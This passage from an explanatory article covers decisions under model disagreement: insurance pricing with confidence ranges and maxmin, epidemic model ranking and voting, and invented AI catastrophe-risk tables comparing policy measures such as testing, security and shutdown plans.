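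3. **Rate the stakes from 0 to 1.** This contract is the insurer's whole business, but nobody's life depends on it, so the insurer chooses 0.75.
4. **Decide how much confidence the stakes require.** This insurer accepts low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.9, and high above that.
5. **Apply a decision rule to the chosen range.** They use *maxmin expected utility*, which picks the option with the best result under the least favourable probability in the range. For an insurer, that is the highest probability of a hurricane.

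The same contract would have these minimum prices at different stakes:

| Stakes | Confidence required | Range of p | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Medium | 0.68% to 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Above 0.9 | High | 0.61% to 0.91% | $5,910 |

At stakes of 0.75, the price is $5,760, slightly above the weighted-average price. Doubling the average probability as a safety margin would give $6,440. The differences matter more if the insurer sells 20 contracts and divides the cost of the reserve among them. The price per contract is then $970 with the average, $1,010 with the confidence approach, and $1,690 with doubling.

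The method uses the order of the models' scores but not their exact size, so errors in the scores do less harm. It also separates the evidence from the insurer's attitude to risk. People must still make several judgements, including where to draw the line between medium and high confidence. Roussos and colleagues first considered placing the set of eight models in the high-confidence group, but the eighth model had been built for a different region. They moved the boundary so that no decision would depend on that model.

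The method is much less helpful when nobody can identify a best model or rank the others. If there is a trusted central estimate, the insurer can add models in order of their distance from it. The insurer can also weight the models equally and use the middle 50% or 80% of a bell curve fitted to their results. If equal weights are also unjustified, the insurer has only the full range of results, which Roussos and colleagues would treat as providing low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a range wider than the models support, possibly from 0% to 100%.

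AI risk models are close to this worst case. The invented hurricane probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5, while the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration began at 0.1% and 25%. The stakes, human extinction, are also about as high as they can be. Under the maxmin rule with a range of 0.1% to 25%, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worth taking if it costs less than 25% of the damage. If the range extends to 100%, almost any cost is acceptable. But precautions can be dangerous too. For example, if careful developers halt, less careful ones might be left in the lead. When acting and waiting have about equally bad worst cases, the rule gives little guidance.

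### Agreeing on measures but not on the risk

Some decisions require only a choice between measures, not an agreed estimate of the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different figures for yearly damage but rank measures A, B and C in the same order. They suggest that the shared ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the figures.

Epidemic models provide some evidence. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to compare four policies for reopening workplaces in a typical American county of 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams' 17 models gave widely different numbers of infections if everything reopened at once, but all of them ranked that policy worst for infections. The combined models gave a median of 48,100 infections under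 full reopening and 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed for six months.

Agreement on a ranking depends on agreement about the goal. When Shea and colleagues ranked the policies by how many days workplaces would be closed, the order reversed. The models also agreed less about which policy was most likely to cause a second outbreak. They probably agreed on infections largely because, in all of them, people who meet less often infect each other less. AI risk models share no mechanism that is as well established. Even for a known disease, it may be unclear how well a measure will work in practice. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, which uses Ebola as its example, recommends examining that uncertainty together with uncertainty about how the disease spreads.

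When rankings differ, one option is to count each model's preferred action as a vote. Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022), in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, give an example with four model scores, 0, 200, 10 and 20, where a score below 25 favours action 1. Three of the scores favour action 1, but the average is 57.5, which favours action 2. Voting prevents the outlier from deciding the result. It also avoids comparing numbers that may be defined differently in each model. In the two disease outbreaks they studied, all four voting rules chose the same measure as averaging.

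To see how this might work for AI, consider three invented models of the total risk of catastrophe by 2100. The table shows the risk that remains if a government adopts one of three measures:

| Model | No measure | Tests for dangerous goals | Security against theft | Shutdown plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| B | 2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.09% |

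The highest estimate of the risk is 200 times the lowest, but the ranking of the measures is the same in every row. Testing leaves the least risk, then security, then the shutdown plan. Any weighted average of the three models gives the same order, so a government that can afford only one measure doesn't need to agree on weights to choose one.

It may still need weights to decide whether testing is worth the cost. If testing costs 1% of the damage from a catastrophe, it is worthwhile under model A, where it reduces the risk by 8 percentage points, but not under B or C, where the reductions are 0.8 and 0.05 points.

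The ranking can also flip if the models disagree about what causes the risk. Suppose B and C instead attribute most of it to criminals who steal an AI system. Tests for dangerous goals would then do little, and security would do much more:

| Model | No measure | Tests for dangerous goals | Security against theft | Shutdown plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| B, with theft as the main cause | 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
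| C, with theft as the main cause | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Security now wins a majority vote, two models to one. But with equal weights, the average remaining risk is 4.7% with testing and 5.7% with security, so testing is still better on average. Model A dominates the average because its risk is much larger. If A is badly wrong, voting gives the better answer, but if A is right, following the majority would leave the risk at 16% instead of 12%.

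Some agreement about weights is therefore necessary, though it can be quite rough. If B and C share the remaining weight equally, testing is the better choice whenever A has more than about 11%. Two people who give A 20% and 80% can both recommend testing, while someone who gives it 5% should choose security.
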